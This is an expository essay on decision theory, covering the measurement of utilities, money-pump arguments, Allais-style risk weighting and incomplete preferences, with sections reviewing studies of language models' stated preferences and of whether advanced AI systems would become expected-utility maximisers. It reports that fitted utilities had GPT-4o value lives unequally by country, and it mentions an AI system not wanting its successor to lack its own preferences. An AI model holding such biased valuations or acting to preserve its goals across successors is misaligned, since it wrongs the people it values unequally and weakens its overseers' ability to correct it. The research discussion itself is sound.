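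The method finds the keeper's utilities by assuming that he maximises expected utility, which may look circular. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that measuring any hidden quantity requires assumptions about its observable effects, and that the method can fail. If the keeper turned down the coin toss in favour of going home, no single set of numbers would fit his choices.

### What the numbers measure

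Giving 0 to a bad year and 1 to a good one was a convention. Suppose V is some other function whose expectation also ranks the lotteries as the keeper does. Write β for V(w), and α for V(b) − V(w), which is positive because he prefers b. Each outcome o is as good to him as a U(o) chance of b and a 1 − U(o) chance of w, so V must give both the same value:

V(o) = U(o)(α + β) + (1 − U(o))β = αU(o) + β

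Any alternative to U therefore has the form αU + β, where α is positive and β is a constant. Conversely, every function of this form works, because its expectation is α times the expectation of U, plus β, which puts all lotteries in the same order. The utilities are thus unique up to a positive affine transformation.

With α = 50 and β = 10, a good year has a utility of 60, home 40 and a bad year 10. Staying has an expected utility of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45, which is more than 40, so the keeper still stays. Squaring the original utilities also preserves the order of the outcomes, but it is not an affine transformation and can change his choice. The keeper who valued home at 0.8 refused a station worth 0.7. Squaring lowers his utility for home to 0.64 but leaves the station at 0.7, because 1 and 0 don't change, so he would now accept.

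Temperature works the same way. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it is meaningless to call the second temperature twice the first. Ratios between differences, however, stay the same when the scale changes. The difference in utility between a bad year and home is 1.5 times the difference between home and a good year on either scale (0.6 / 0.4 or 30 / 20). This ratio is also the odds of a good year at which the keeper is indifferent between home and the station, so he will gamble on the station if a good year is more than 1.5 times as likely as a bad one.

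The utilities do not measure how strongly he feels. Another keeper who felt every joy and misery half as intensely would give the same answers to every standard gamble, and so have the same utilities. Two people's utilities also have no common unit, because α and β can be chosen separately for each person. The shipwreck's −9 is negative only because of where zero was set.

### Probabilities from preferences

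In the standard gamble the agent is given the probabilities, but the keeper's 0.7 for good conditions is his own estimate. Ramsey showed how to derive both the utilities and the probabilities from an agent's preferences.

His method needs a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, such as that the number of stars is even. Call it N, and suppose the keeper is indifferent between two deals:

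- a good year if N is true, and a bad year if it is false
- a bad year if N is true, and a good year if it is false

If he ranks deals by expected utility, he must give N a probability of 1/2, because any other value would make one deal better than the other. N can now replace a fair coin. With a good year at 1 and a bad year at 0, an outcome that he finds exactly as good as either deal has a utility of 0.5. An outcome halfway between that one and a good year has a utility of 0.75, and so on. If he can find an outcome at each halfway point, six comparisons are enough to place the utility of going home between 0.594 and 0.609.

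The keeper's utilities then reveal his probabilities. Suppose he is indifferent between an outcome a and a deal that gives b if X is true and c if it is false. Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for the probability of X gives

P(X) = [U(a) − U(c)] / [U(b) − U(c)]

Staying at the station is a deal of this kind, because he gets a good year if conditions are good and a bad year otherwise. If he is indifferent between staying and a year at the harbour light, which he has already valued at 0.7, then his probability of good conditions is (0.7 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.7.

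In 1954, Savage started with bets instead. The keeper chooses between two bets. The first wins him a new pipe if conditions at the station are good, and the second wins him the same pipe if some other event happens. If he prefers the first, he must think good conditions are more likely, provided that the pipe is worth the same to him in any weather. To turn this comparison into a number, we draw one of a hundred numbered slips from a hat. If he does not care which slip he bets on, each has a probability of 0.01 for him. If he is indifferent between betting on good conditions and betting on seventy of the slips, his probability of good conditions is 0.7. He can then answer standard gambles with slips in place of stated chances.

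Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event E fails to happen, the choice between them should depend only on their outcomes if E happens. His axioms yield a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Ramsey's do the same, but both results depend on assumptions about how many options exist. Ramsey needs a neutral proposition with probability 1/2 and an outcome halfway in value between any two others, while Savage needs events that the agent can divide into ever smaller equally likely parts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* doubts that anyone could seriously regard such conditions as requirements of rationality. That doubt seems right, because a keeper can be rational while owning too few things to fill every gap on Ramsey's scale.

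Jeffrey's version leaves more open. Nobody gives the agent stated chances or a hat full of slips from outside, and its ranking of propositions then fits many pairs of probability and utility functions. Here are two such pairs for the keeper before he has made up his mind:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| He stays and the year is good | Probability 0.35, utility 1 | Probability 0.448, utility 1 |
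| He stays and the year is bad | Probability 0.15, utility 0 | Probability 0.072, utility 0 |
| He goes home | Probability 0.5, utility 0.6 | Probability 0.48, utility 0.8 |

The first pair is the keeper's earlier one, in which "I stay" has a utility of 0.7 and going home has 0.6. In the second, "I stay" has a utility of 0.448 / 0.52, or about 0.86, and going home has 0.8. The two pairs also rank every other combination of the three possibilities the same way, so no preference among these propositions can distinguish them. But the chance of a good year if he stays is 0.7 in the first pair and about 0.86 in the second.

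The general rule for moving between such pairs is

P′(X) = P(X) · [cU(X) + d]

U′(X) = [aU(X) + b] / [cU(X) + d]

where a, b, c and d are fixed numbers with ad greater than bc. The quantity cU(X) + d must be positive for every proposition, and must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities still sum to 1. The table uses a = 1.28, b = 0, c = 0.8 and d = 0.48. If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and the utilities undergo an ordinary positive affine transformation. This is the only possibility when utilities have no upper or lower limit, since cU(X) + d would otherwise turn negative somewhere. For an agent with bounded utilities, the theorist needs some further evidence about its beliefs, such as which of two propositions it finds more likely.

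### Utilities from noisy choices

All these methods start from the agent's preferences, but an observer sees only its choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives several reasons why the two may differ. An indifferent agent must still pick something, and its pick looks like a preference. An agent may turn down a real banana because it thinks the banana is wax. The offer can also change the agent's beliefs. Someone who had to choose between peace in Syria and a lottery between peace in Syria and being able to play the piano would learn something remarkable about the world from the offer.

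Real choosers are also inconsistent. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model in which each option has a mean and a spread instead of a fixed value. Each time the agent compares two options, it draws a value for each from a bell curve and picks the higher one. If the draws are independent, the probability that it picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

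Here μ is an option's mean, σ is its spread, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose someone asks the keeper on a hundred evenings whether he would rather go home or take the harbour light, and he picks the harbour light 76 times. If both spreads are 1, the harbour light's mean is about 1 higher than the mean for going home. The predictions stay the same if we add a constant to every mean or multiply all the means and spreads by the same positive number, so the scale is again unique only up to a positive affine transformation.

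Thurstone's distances, however, come from how often an agent changes its mind, while von Neumann's come from the risks it will accept. Most people would take £11 over £10 every time, although little is at stake, but might waver for months between two houses. If an agent never wavered, the Thurstonian model could rank its options but not determine the distances between them. A researcher therefore has to check Thurstonian means against choices between lotteries before treating them as utilities in von Neumann's sense.

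### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied Thurstone's model to large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary language models, asked each which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times, and they averaged the results over both orders of the options. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. They fitted Thurstone's model to a first batch of answers, then concentrated on pairs whose estimated mean utilities were close or whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

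The researchers tested transitivity by sampling triples of outcomes and calculating the probability of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. For the largest models, the probability was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as for any other option, and compared it with the expected utility of its prizes. The average gap was smaller in larger models, which is some evidence that the two ways of measuring distance agree. In another test, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest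 fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

The results that drew the most attention concerned human lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. From these curves they calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 10 American lives came out equal to 1 Japanese life.

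The main criticism of the method is that a forced choice may create the preferences it is supposed to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of countries from this experiment on both a four-point scale, which required it to favour one country, and a five-point scale, which added a neutral midpoint. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as before. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, and all 11 countries got the same score.

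Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that a model with no strong preference often gives the same letter whichever option comes first. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict the models' other choices much better. But averaging does not correct for an indifferent model that breaks ties by some feature of the options, such as the name of a country, because that model picks the same option in either order.

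A mere tie-break should no longer decide the choice once one side offers many more lives, so the tenfold exchange rate suggests something stronger. But that rate comes from fitted curves, whereas Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, so the two studies do not measure quite the same thing. GPT-4o may also have chosen the neutral answer because it learned in training that this is the proper reply to such questions. Neither experiment can establish which format reveals the model's preference, if it has a stable one.

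The evidence for completeness has the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is exactly indifferent between two options also has complete preferences. An agent that cannot rank the options will still answer "A" or "B" if those are the only replies allowed.

A fitted utility function should also predict choices between new options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by rewriting outcomes from the original study in seven versions, from least to most desirable. After checking these seven-version ladders, they kept 100 and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it over a given statement at least as often. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences showed no dip in how often the model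 chose the outcome, and the best model reached 80.1 per cent. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Many models therefore preferred an improved version to a worse one, but chose it less often against a third option.

One small dip is enough to fail this test, so the low scores do not mean that the models choose at random. Most sequences still trended reliably upward. But larger models were not consistently more coherent. The smallest, middle and largest versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent without step-by-step reasoning, and all three scored higher with it.

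*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, and what a model says it prefers may have little effect on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the Thurstonian fit on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then gave each model writing and translation tasks and told it that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

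Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the incentive had no clear effect. The models could have done better work, because judges preferred what they produced after a direct appeal for effort to what they produced from the ordinary prompt in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real. But their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, so what they read about the consequences made some difference. In decision theory, a utility function should cover every choice that affects the outcomes it scores, but the utilities fitted to these models' answers did not predict how well they worked.

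## Why maximise expected utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, but not that anyone ought to have such preferences. A keeper who learns that staying has an expected utility of 0.7 and leaving 0.6 can still ask why he should care about a probability-weighted total when the coming year will be either good or bad.

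### The long run

One answer is that an agent who maximises expected utility does better over many choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this argument by William Feller, who relied on the laws of large numbers. If an agent takes the same gamble repeatedly, and the results do not influence one another, its average utility per gamble will almost certainly approach the gamble's expected utility. Suppose the keeper could accept the year at the rock many times, with a 0.7 chance of a good year each time. The chance that he averages less than the utility of 0.6 he would get at home is 30 per cent after one year, about 15 per cent after ten, and about 1 per cent after a hundred.

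But the keeper is deciding about one year. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and the options differ each time. Feller's argument also requires that each gamble's probabilities and value be unaffected by the others. A patient who is still ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay ill after the next, because resistant bacteria may have spread. Winning $1 million ten times is not worth ten times as much as winning it once. And the laws of large numbers give only a high probability, so a maximiser can be unlucky for any length of time.

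A defender could reply that a life contains many different gambles, and that some versions of the laws of large numbers cover such a mixture as long as no single gamble dwarfs the others. This is a decent argument for maximising expected utility in small, frequent choices. The argument is much weaker for someone deciding whether to spend a dangerous year alone on a rock, because that choice may well dwarf the others.

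### Money pumps

A different defence starts from the axioms and tries to show that an agent who violates them will pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank brings more prestige for only slightly less money. But he prefers assistant to full, because it pays so much more.

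The professor starts with the full professorship. He pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. He prefers each new contract to the one he gives up, but he ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

A professor who knows that three offers are coming can escape by working backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. He would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave him with a full professorship and $60 less. He likes that less than the assistant professorship, so he stops after the first swap. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to the one he had.

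Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean now makes up to three, and stops as soon as the professor accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship.

The professor could keep his full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. But he would accept the third, since he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full one. Refusing the second offer therefore means becoming an assistant professor, and he would rather be an associate, so he would accept the second. Refusing the first offer therefore means becoming an associate professor. He would rather stay a full professor and pay $20, so he pays, even though he can see all three offers in advance.

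Earlier pumps of this kind depended on the assumption that an agent would trust itself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that a pump doesn't need this assumption when each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, as it does here. Gustafsson also describes a longer series in which the professor pays over $1,000,000 if his preferences stay cyclic as he gets poorer.

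The argument makes several assumptions. If the professor prefers one contract to another, he must be willing to pay some small sum for it. His choice at each step must depend only on what he can still get, not on what he has already turned down. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a dean.

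The professor might object that paying to keep his post is a different outcome from keeping it for free, just as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying home. Gustafsson replies, using a limit similar to Broome's, that outcomes count as different only if rationality permits preferring one to the other.

Some cycles look more reasonable than the professor's. In a puzzle by Warren Quinn, a man is attached to a machine with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each step up earns him $10,000 and strengthens an electric shock by an amount too small to feel. He can never turn the dial down. At every setting he prefers to go one step further, but at 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would give it all back to return to 0. Each step is acceptable compared with refusing it, even though the series as a whole is unacceptable. Gustafsson's pump works for cycles of any length, so if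 it succeeds, at least one of the man's preferences is irrational, though the pump doesn't show which one.

### The pump for independence

In the earlier coin toss, the keeper goes to the stores depot on tails. He violates independence if he prefers the harbour light to the rock but prefers "the rock on heads" to "the harbour light on heads".

The keeper has the arrangement with the rock. A clerk tells him that if the coin lands heads, he may swap the rock for the harbour light. The keeper knows he would make the swap, so his arrangement has in effect become the one he likes less. The clerk offers to cancel the swap in advance for a shilling, and the keeper pays. He could have kept the same arrangement for free by refusing to pay and then refusing the swap.

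This argument depends heavily on separability. Once the coin has landed heads, the depot is out of reach, and separability implies that it should no longer affect the keeper's choice. But a keeper who violates independence may care about what could have happened. He could decide before the toss to keep the rock, then stick to his plan. Decision theorists call this resolute choice.

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice fails. If the keeper still prefers the harbour light after the toss, sticking to the plan means acting against a preference that already takes account of everything he cares about. If he changes his preference when he adopts the plan, he no longer has the preferences that the argument criticises. The second point is strong, but the first is weaker because it assumes that only the keeper's preference at the moment of choice counts, which a resolute agent denies.

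Gustafsson needs further assumptions, including completeness and transitivity, to defend the version of independence that the representation theorem requires. For continuity, he has only something close to a money pump. The keeper who turns down a better posting if it carries any risk of drowning would pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-ten chance of drowning as to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls this quasi-exploitation because the agent gets a little safety for its money and so has no guaranteed loss.

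### Two readings of utility

Even if every rational agent must satisfy the axioms, it is not obvious that this gives anyone a reason to maximise expected utility, because that depends on what utility is.

On one reading, utility is only a summary of preferences. Saying that staying has more expected utility for the keeper then just means that he prefers to stay. "Maximise utility" cannot explain his preference or give him a reason for it, because the preference comes first and determines the numbers. The numbers are still useful for checking whether his preferences are consistent, because his answers about simple gambles commit him to answers about complicated ones, such as the coin toss he had never considered.

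On the other reading, utility is a strength of desire that exists before the agent compares any gambles. Utility can then explain preferences, but we still need a reason why the agent should multiply its desires by probabilities and add up the results, rather than give extra weight to the worst case. The representation theorem cannot provide that reason. The missing premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition, is that an agent whose preferences fit a probability function and a utility function really has the beliefs and desires those functions describe. Critics object that the same preferences also fit descriptions of an agent who does not maximise expected utility.

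For example, the keeper is indifferent between going home and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of a good year and a 0.4 chance of a bad one. On a scale where a bad year is 0 and a good year is 1, his desire for home is 0.6 if he takes the probability at face value, but only 0.36 if he is so cautious that he squares the probability of the good year (0.6² = 0.36). We can't tell from this gamble alone which description is right.

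### The Allais choices and risk weighting

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people seem to reject expected utility. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 11 | Tickets 1–10 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Lottery B | Nothing | $500 million | $100 million |
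| Lottery C | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| Lottery D | Nothing | $500 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain and B might leave them with nothing. They also prefer D to C, because both are long shots and D has the much bigger prize. Let x, y and z be the utilities of $500 million, $100 million and nothing. A has a higher expected utility than B if

0.11y > 0.10x + 0.01z

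C has a higher expected utility than D exactly when A has a higher expected utility than B, so no utility function can produce both preferences. A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where A matches C and B matches D, so the two preferences together violate independence.

Savage thought these preferences were a mistake. Others redescribe the outcomes, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain $100 million includes a bitter disappointment that getting nothing in lottery D does not. This makes the preferences consistent with maximising expected utility, but it raises Broome's worry about unlimited redescription.

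The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed the strongest rival theory in 2013. She holds that the Allais preferences are rational and that agents may differ in their attitude to risk as well as in their beliefs and desires. Her formula starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. If the outcomes run from o₁, the worst, to oₙ, the best, the value of a lottery is

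U(o₁) + r(P₂) · [U(o₂) − U(o₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) · [U(oₙ) − U(oₙ₋₁)]

Here P₂ is the chance of getting o₂ or better, and so on. The function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

Suppose such an agent assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning $100 million and 2 to winning $500 million. Lottery A is worth 1 and lottery B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent prefers A to B. Lottery C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and lottery D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent prefers D to C.

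Buchak's theory also fits a keeper whose choices the standard gamble fails to predict. Suppose his desire for home is 0.36 and he squares probabilities. The station, with its 0.7 chance of a good year, is worth 0.49 to him, so he accepts it over going home. The earlier coin toss between home and the station is worth 0.85² × 0.36 + 0.35² × 0.64, or about 0.34, so he would rather go home for certain. An expected-utility maximiser who gave the same answer to the standard gamble would accept the toss.

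The main reply to Buchak is another money pump, and Gustafsson gives one that targets the Allais preferences directly. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person gets lottery B or lottery C, and an exploiter will then offer to swap B for A, or C for D, for two dollars. Someone with the Allais preferences would accept either swap. But before the toss, an even chance of B or C gives the same odds as an even chance of A or D: 5 per cent for $500 million, 50 per cent for $100 million and 45 per cent for nothing. The person can foresee paying two dollars for no overall gain, so they will pay one dollar before the toss to cancel the later offer, even though they could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

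Buchak's defenders can answer that the person should choose a whole plan before the toss and carry it out, which brings the argument back to separability. The pump shows that an agent that decides one step at a time can lose by weighting risk. It is less troubling for an agent that can commit to plans or has only a one-step decision to make, such as whether to sign up for another year.

### Incomplete preferences

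An agent can also depart from expected utility by having no preference between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, an electrician who has never thought much about becoming a singer or an astronaut. She prefers neither career to the other, and an extra $100 for singing would not change that, so she has a gap in her preferences rather than a tie.

Jane could fill the gap in her preferences without giving up any she already has, whereas the man with the dial would have to change at least one of his. Some philosophers therefore require only that rational preferences could be extended to satisfy the axioms. The drawback is that many utility functions may then fit the same agent.

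Jane's response to the $100 is the usual evidence for a gap. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) distinguish three forms of this kind of argument and work out which assumptions about rationality each form needs to reveal a gap. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

An agent with gaps in its preferences seems open to exploitation. Suppose the keeper cannot rank a year at the lighthouse against a year nursing his mother, and still cannot when either option costs him a pound or two. If he has the lighthouse, he may swap it for nursing, then swap nursing for the lighthouse minus a pound. He has then lost a pound without choosing anything he liked less than what he gave up. But nothing forced him to make the second swap, so an exploiter could not count on it.

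Gustafsson has a version that does force the loss. The keeper begins with the lighthouse, and a clerk makes up to four offers, stopping when he accepts one:

1. The lighthouse minus £1.
2. The lighthouse minus £2.
3. Nursing his mother.
4. Nursing his mother minus £1.

If the keeper reaches the fourth offer, he could reasonably take it or keep the lighthouse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving him with nursing minus £1, and cannot get him anything he prefers to nursing. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent avoids such a risk, so the keeper would accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer he would be choosing between the lighthouse minus £2 and nursing, and could reasonably pick either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving him with the lighthouse minus £2, and cannot get him anything he prefers to the lighthouse minus £1. For the same reason as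 before, he accepts the first offer and pays £1 to keep the lighthouse he already had.

One objection is that the keeper could refuse everything. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a policy that would let him do so safely. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down an option should not later choose anything it likes less than that option. If the keeper has refused the lighthouse minus £1, he will not later take the lighthouse minus £2, and if he has refused nursing, he will not later take nursing minus £1. He therefore has no reason to fear his later choices, and he keeps the lighthouse without paying anything.

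Thornley's policy violates separability, because options that are no longer available affect what the agent does. Gustafsson regards those options as sunk costs. But the policy requires less of the keeper than resolute choice did in the pump for independence, where he had to take the rock even though he preferred the harbour light. Thornley's policy only settles choices between options he has no preference between, so he never acts against a preference. Gustafsson's case for completeness is therefore weaker than his case against cyclic preferences.

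### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove more than this. Thornley defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy (one worse than some other available strategy) unless it maximises expected utility. He argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, does not show whether an agent that violates its axioms will end up worse off, so it cannot show that completeness is necessary.

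A critic commenting on *There are no coherence theorems* objects that, by the same reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because nobody has proved that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem hold everywhere. Thornley answers that he took his definition from earlier writers. The critic has a point about the word "theorem", but the objection does not supply the missing proof. *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the general claim more precise and argues that it is false. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) gives a limited result for a setting where the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state.

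*Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent loses out by having gaps even if nobody exploits it. John and David have to share a pizza, and from time to time somebody offers them a different one. They accept only if both prefer it. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can miss a chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

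They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose this moves them from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni, each in an extra 10 per cent of cases. They end up with anchovy as often as before, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom in 10 per cent of cases. Each man's expected utility rises by 0.1. The essay concludes that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them, and that one without them already has preferences that fit a utility function.

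The essay acknowledges that John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they must agree about which offers are likely. The gain also depends on their refusing every trade across a gap. An agent that looked ahead could accept anchovy in the hope of trading it for pepperoni, without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two. So the example shows that refusing all such trades can be wasteful, but not that every gap is wasteful.

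### Whether advanced agents would become maximisers

Outside pressure might lead an agent to maximise expected utility, whether or not rationality requires it. Some writers expect this to happen with artificial general intelligence (AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans). They argue that developers will work hard to make such systems competent, that competent systems will be unexploitable, and that only expected utility maximisers are unexploitable.

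Bales rejects this argument, although he suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness correctly predicts how such systems would behave. One of his objections is that an agent gains nothing from resisting exploiters it never meets. Real exploiters can also use other methods, such as fraud, threats and better information, which work on perfect maximisers too.

Satisfying the axioms also has disadvantages. The calculations become unmanageable when an agent describes the world in fine detail, and the agent could put that effort into other skills, such as understanding financial markets. An AI system with cyclic preferences might not want its successor to be free of them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the cycle must lack one of those preferences, and may use resources on something the original system does not want.

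Company boards provide some evidence for Bales's view. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. If the three form a board that decides by majority vote, the board has cyclic preferences. Yet many boards in fiercely competitive markets decide by majority vote. Bales accepts the weaker claim that competitive pressure will push advanced systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often meet and in which someone is likely to exploit them.

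Even if we knew that agents would maximise expected utility, we would know little about what they would do. Like Shah, Bales points out that any behaviour fits some utility function, and concludes that predicting an agent's behaviour requires some independent knowledge of its goals.

The justifications for maximising also constrain only the form of an agent's preferences, not their content. The laws of large numbers apply to any utilities, and an agent whose preferences cycle or reverse is open to money pumps whatever the options are. The keeper who prefers storms to calm is as safe from the clerk's money pump as one with ordinary tastes, if both have consistent preferences.

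### Accepting an offer across a gap

Gaps complicate the definition of an acceptable arrangement as one at least as good as the outside option. We can model them by giving the agent several utility functions and saying that it prefers one option to another only if all of them agree. Suppose the keeper's outside option is now a year nursing his mother, and his utility functions place it anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The station, at 0.7, falls within this range, so neither option is at least as good as the other. The station is therefore not acceptable by the definition, but the keeper has no reason to refuse it either.

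The authority could improve the offer by sending him in a calmer season, with a 0.8 chance of a good year. He prefers this to the original offer, but 0.8 is still within the range, so he has no preference between the station and nursing. The offer would clearly be worth accepting only if the chance were above 0.9, and clearly worth refusing only if it were below 0.5. If he turns down the original offer, the authority cannot conclude that he wants slightly better terms or prefers to nurse his mother.

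His choice may depend on where he starts. If he keeps what he has whenever he faces a gap, as John and David did, he will stay at the station when he is already there and turn down the same post when he is already nursing his mother. He doesn't have to follow that rule, since either choice is open to him. But if he turns down the calmer season to nurse his mother, Thornley's policy would rule out leaving her later for the original offer.

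## Acceptable compared with what: the missing zero

Suppose one lighthouse keeper gives another year on the rock a utility of 5, and a colleague gives it −5. The lighthouse authority can't tell from these numbers who will accept. The first man should refuse if going home scores 8 for him, and the second should accept if going home scores −9. Even the signs are a matter of convention. Subtracting 10 from every utility on the first man's list is a positive affine transformation, so it turns his 5 into −5 without changing any of his choices.

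### A constant that seems to change a choice

A forum post, *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, gives an example in which adding a constant to an agent's utilities seems to change its choice. The agent assigns a utility of 3 to vanilla ice cream and 8 to chocolate. It prefers a 50 per cent chance of chocolate, worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, to vanilla for certain, worth 3. Adding 4 to both utilities makes vanilla 7 and chocolate 12. The chance of chocolate now seems to be worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is less than 7, so the agent should apparently switch to vanilla.

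The mistake is that the calculation implicitly left "neither" at 0 both times. If the agent fails to get chocolate, it gets no ice cream, and the utility of that outcome must also go up by 4. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which beats vanilla by 1, as before.

Adding a constant to every outcome raises each option's value by the same amount only if each option's probabilities sum to 1. The faulty calculation left out half of the gamble's probability, so the gamble's value rose by 2 while vanilla's rose by 4. The gamble's value also depends on what the agent gets in the missing half. If the agent got vanilla whenever it missed out on chocolate, the gamble would be worth 5.5 before the constant was added and 9.5 after, and would beat certain vanilla by 2.5 both times.

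One reply to the post recommends reasoning only with ratios of utility differences, which stay the same under any permitted change of scale. Going from nothing to chocolate is 8/3 times as good as going from nothing to vanilla, whether or not the agent adds 4 to every utility. Calculating the ratio requires the utilities of all three outcomes, including "neither".

The keeper can make the same mistake by forgetting to include home and treating refusal as 0. Subtracting 1 from each utility in his original table shows how this differs from including home.

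| | Good year | Bad year | Home | Expected utility of staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Accept |
| All three lowered by 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | Accept |
| Home left out and treated as 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.3 | Refuse |

In the second row he rightly accepts a year with an expected utility of −0.3, because that is more than −0.4. In the third row he refuses the same year because he has compared it with a zero that has no meaning for him.

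### The outside option and the status quo

The simplest fix is to subtract the utility of the outside option from that of the offer. The year then scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 for the original keeper and 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 for the keeper who longs for company. Changing the scale can change the size of these differences but not their signs, so a score of 0 or more means "accept" on every scale.

Setting zero at the value of refusing requires only the agent's own preferences, and it is the right zero for choosing. But the resulting score is a poor measure of how good the chosen option is. The wretched posting that the keeper accepted to avoid the leaking boat was 0.1 better than refusing, and so was the decent posting, so both get the same score. Someone who wants the keeper to accept can raise the score by making his alternatives worse, which is one reason acceptance may be weak evidence of consent.

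People also measure offers against what they already have. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

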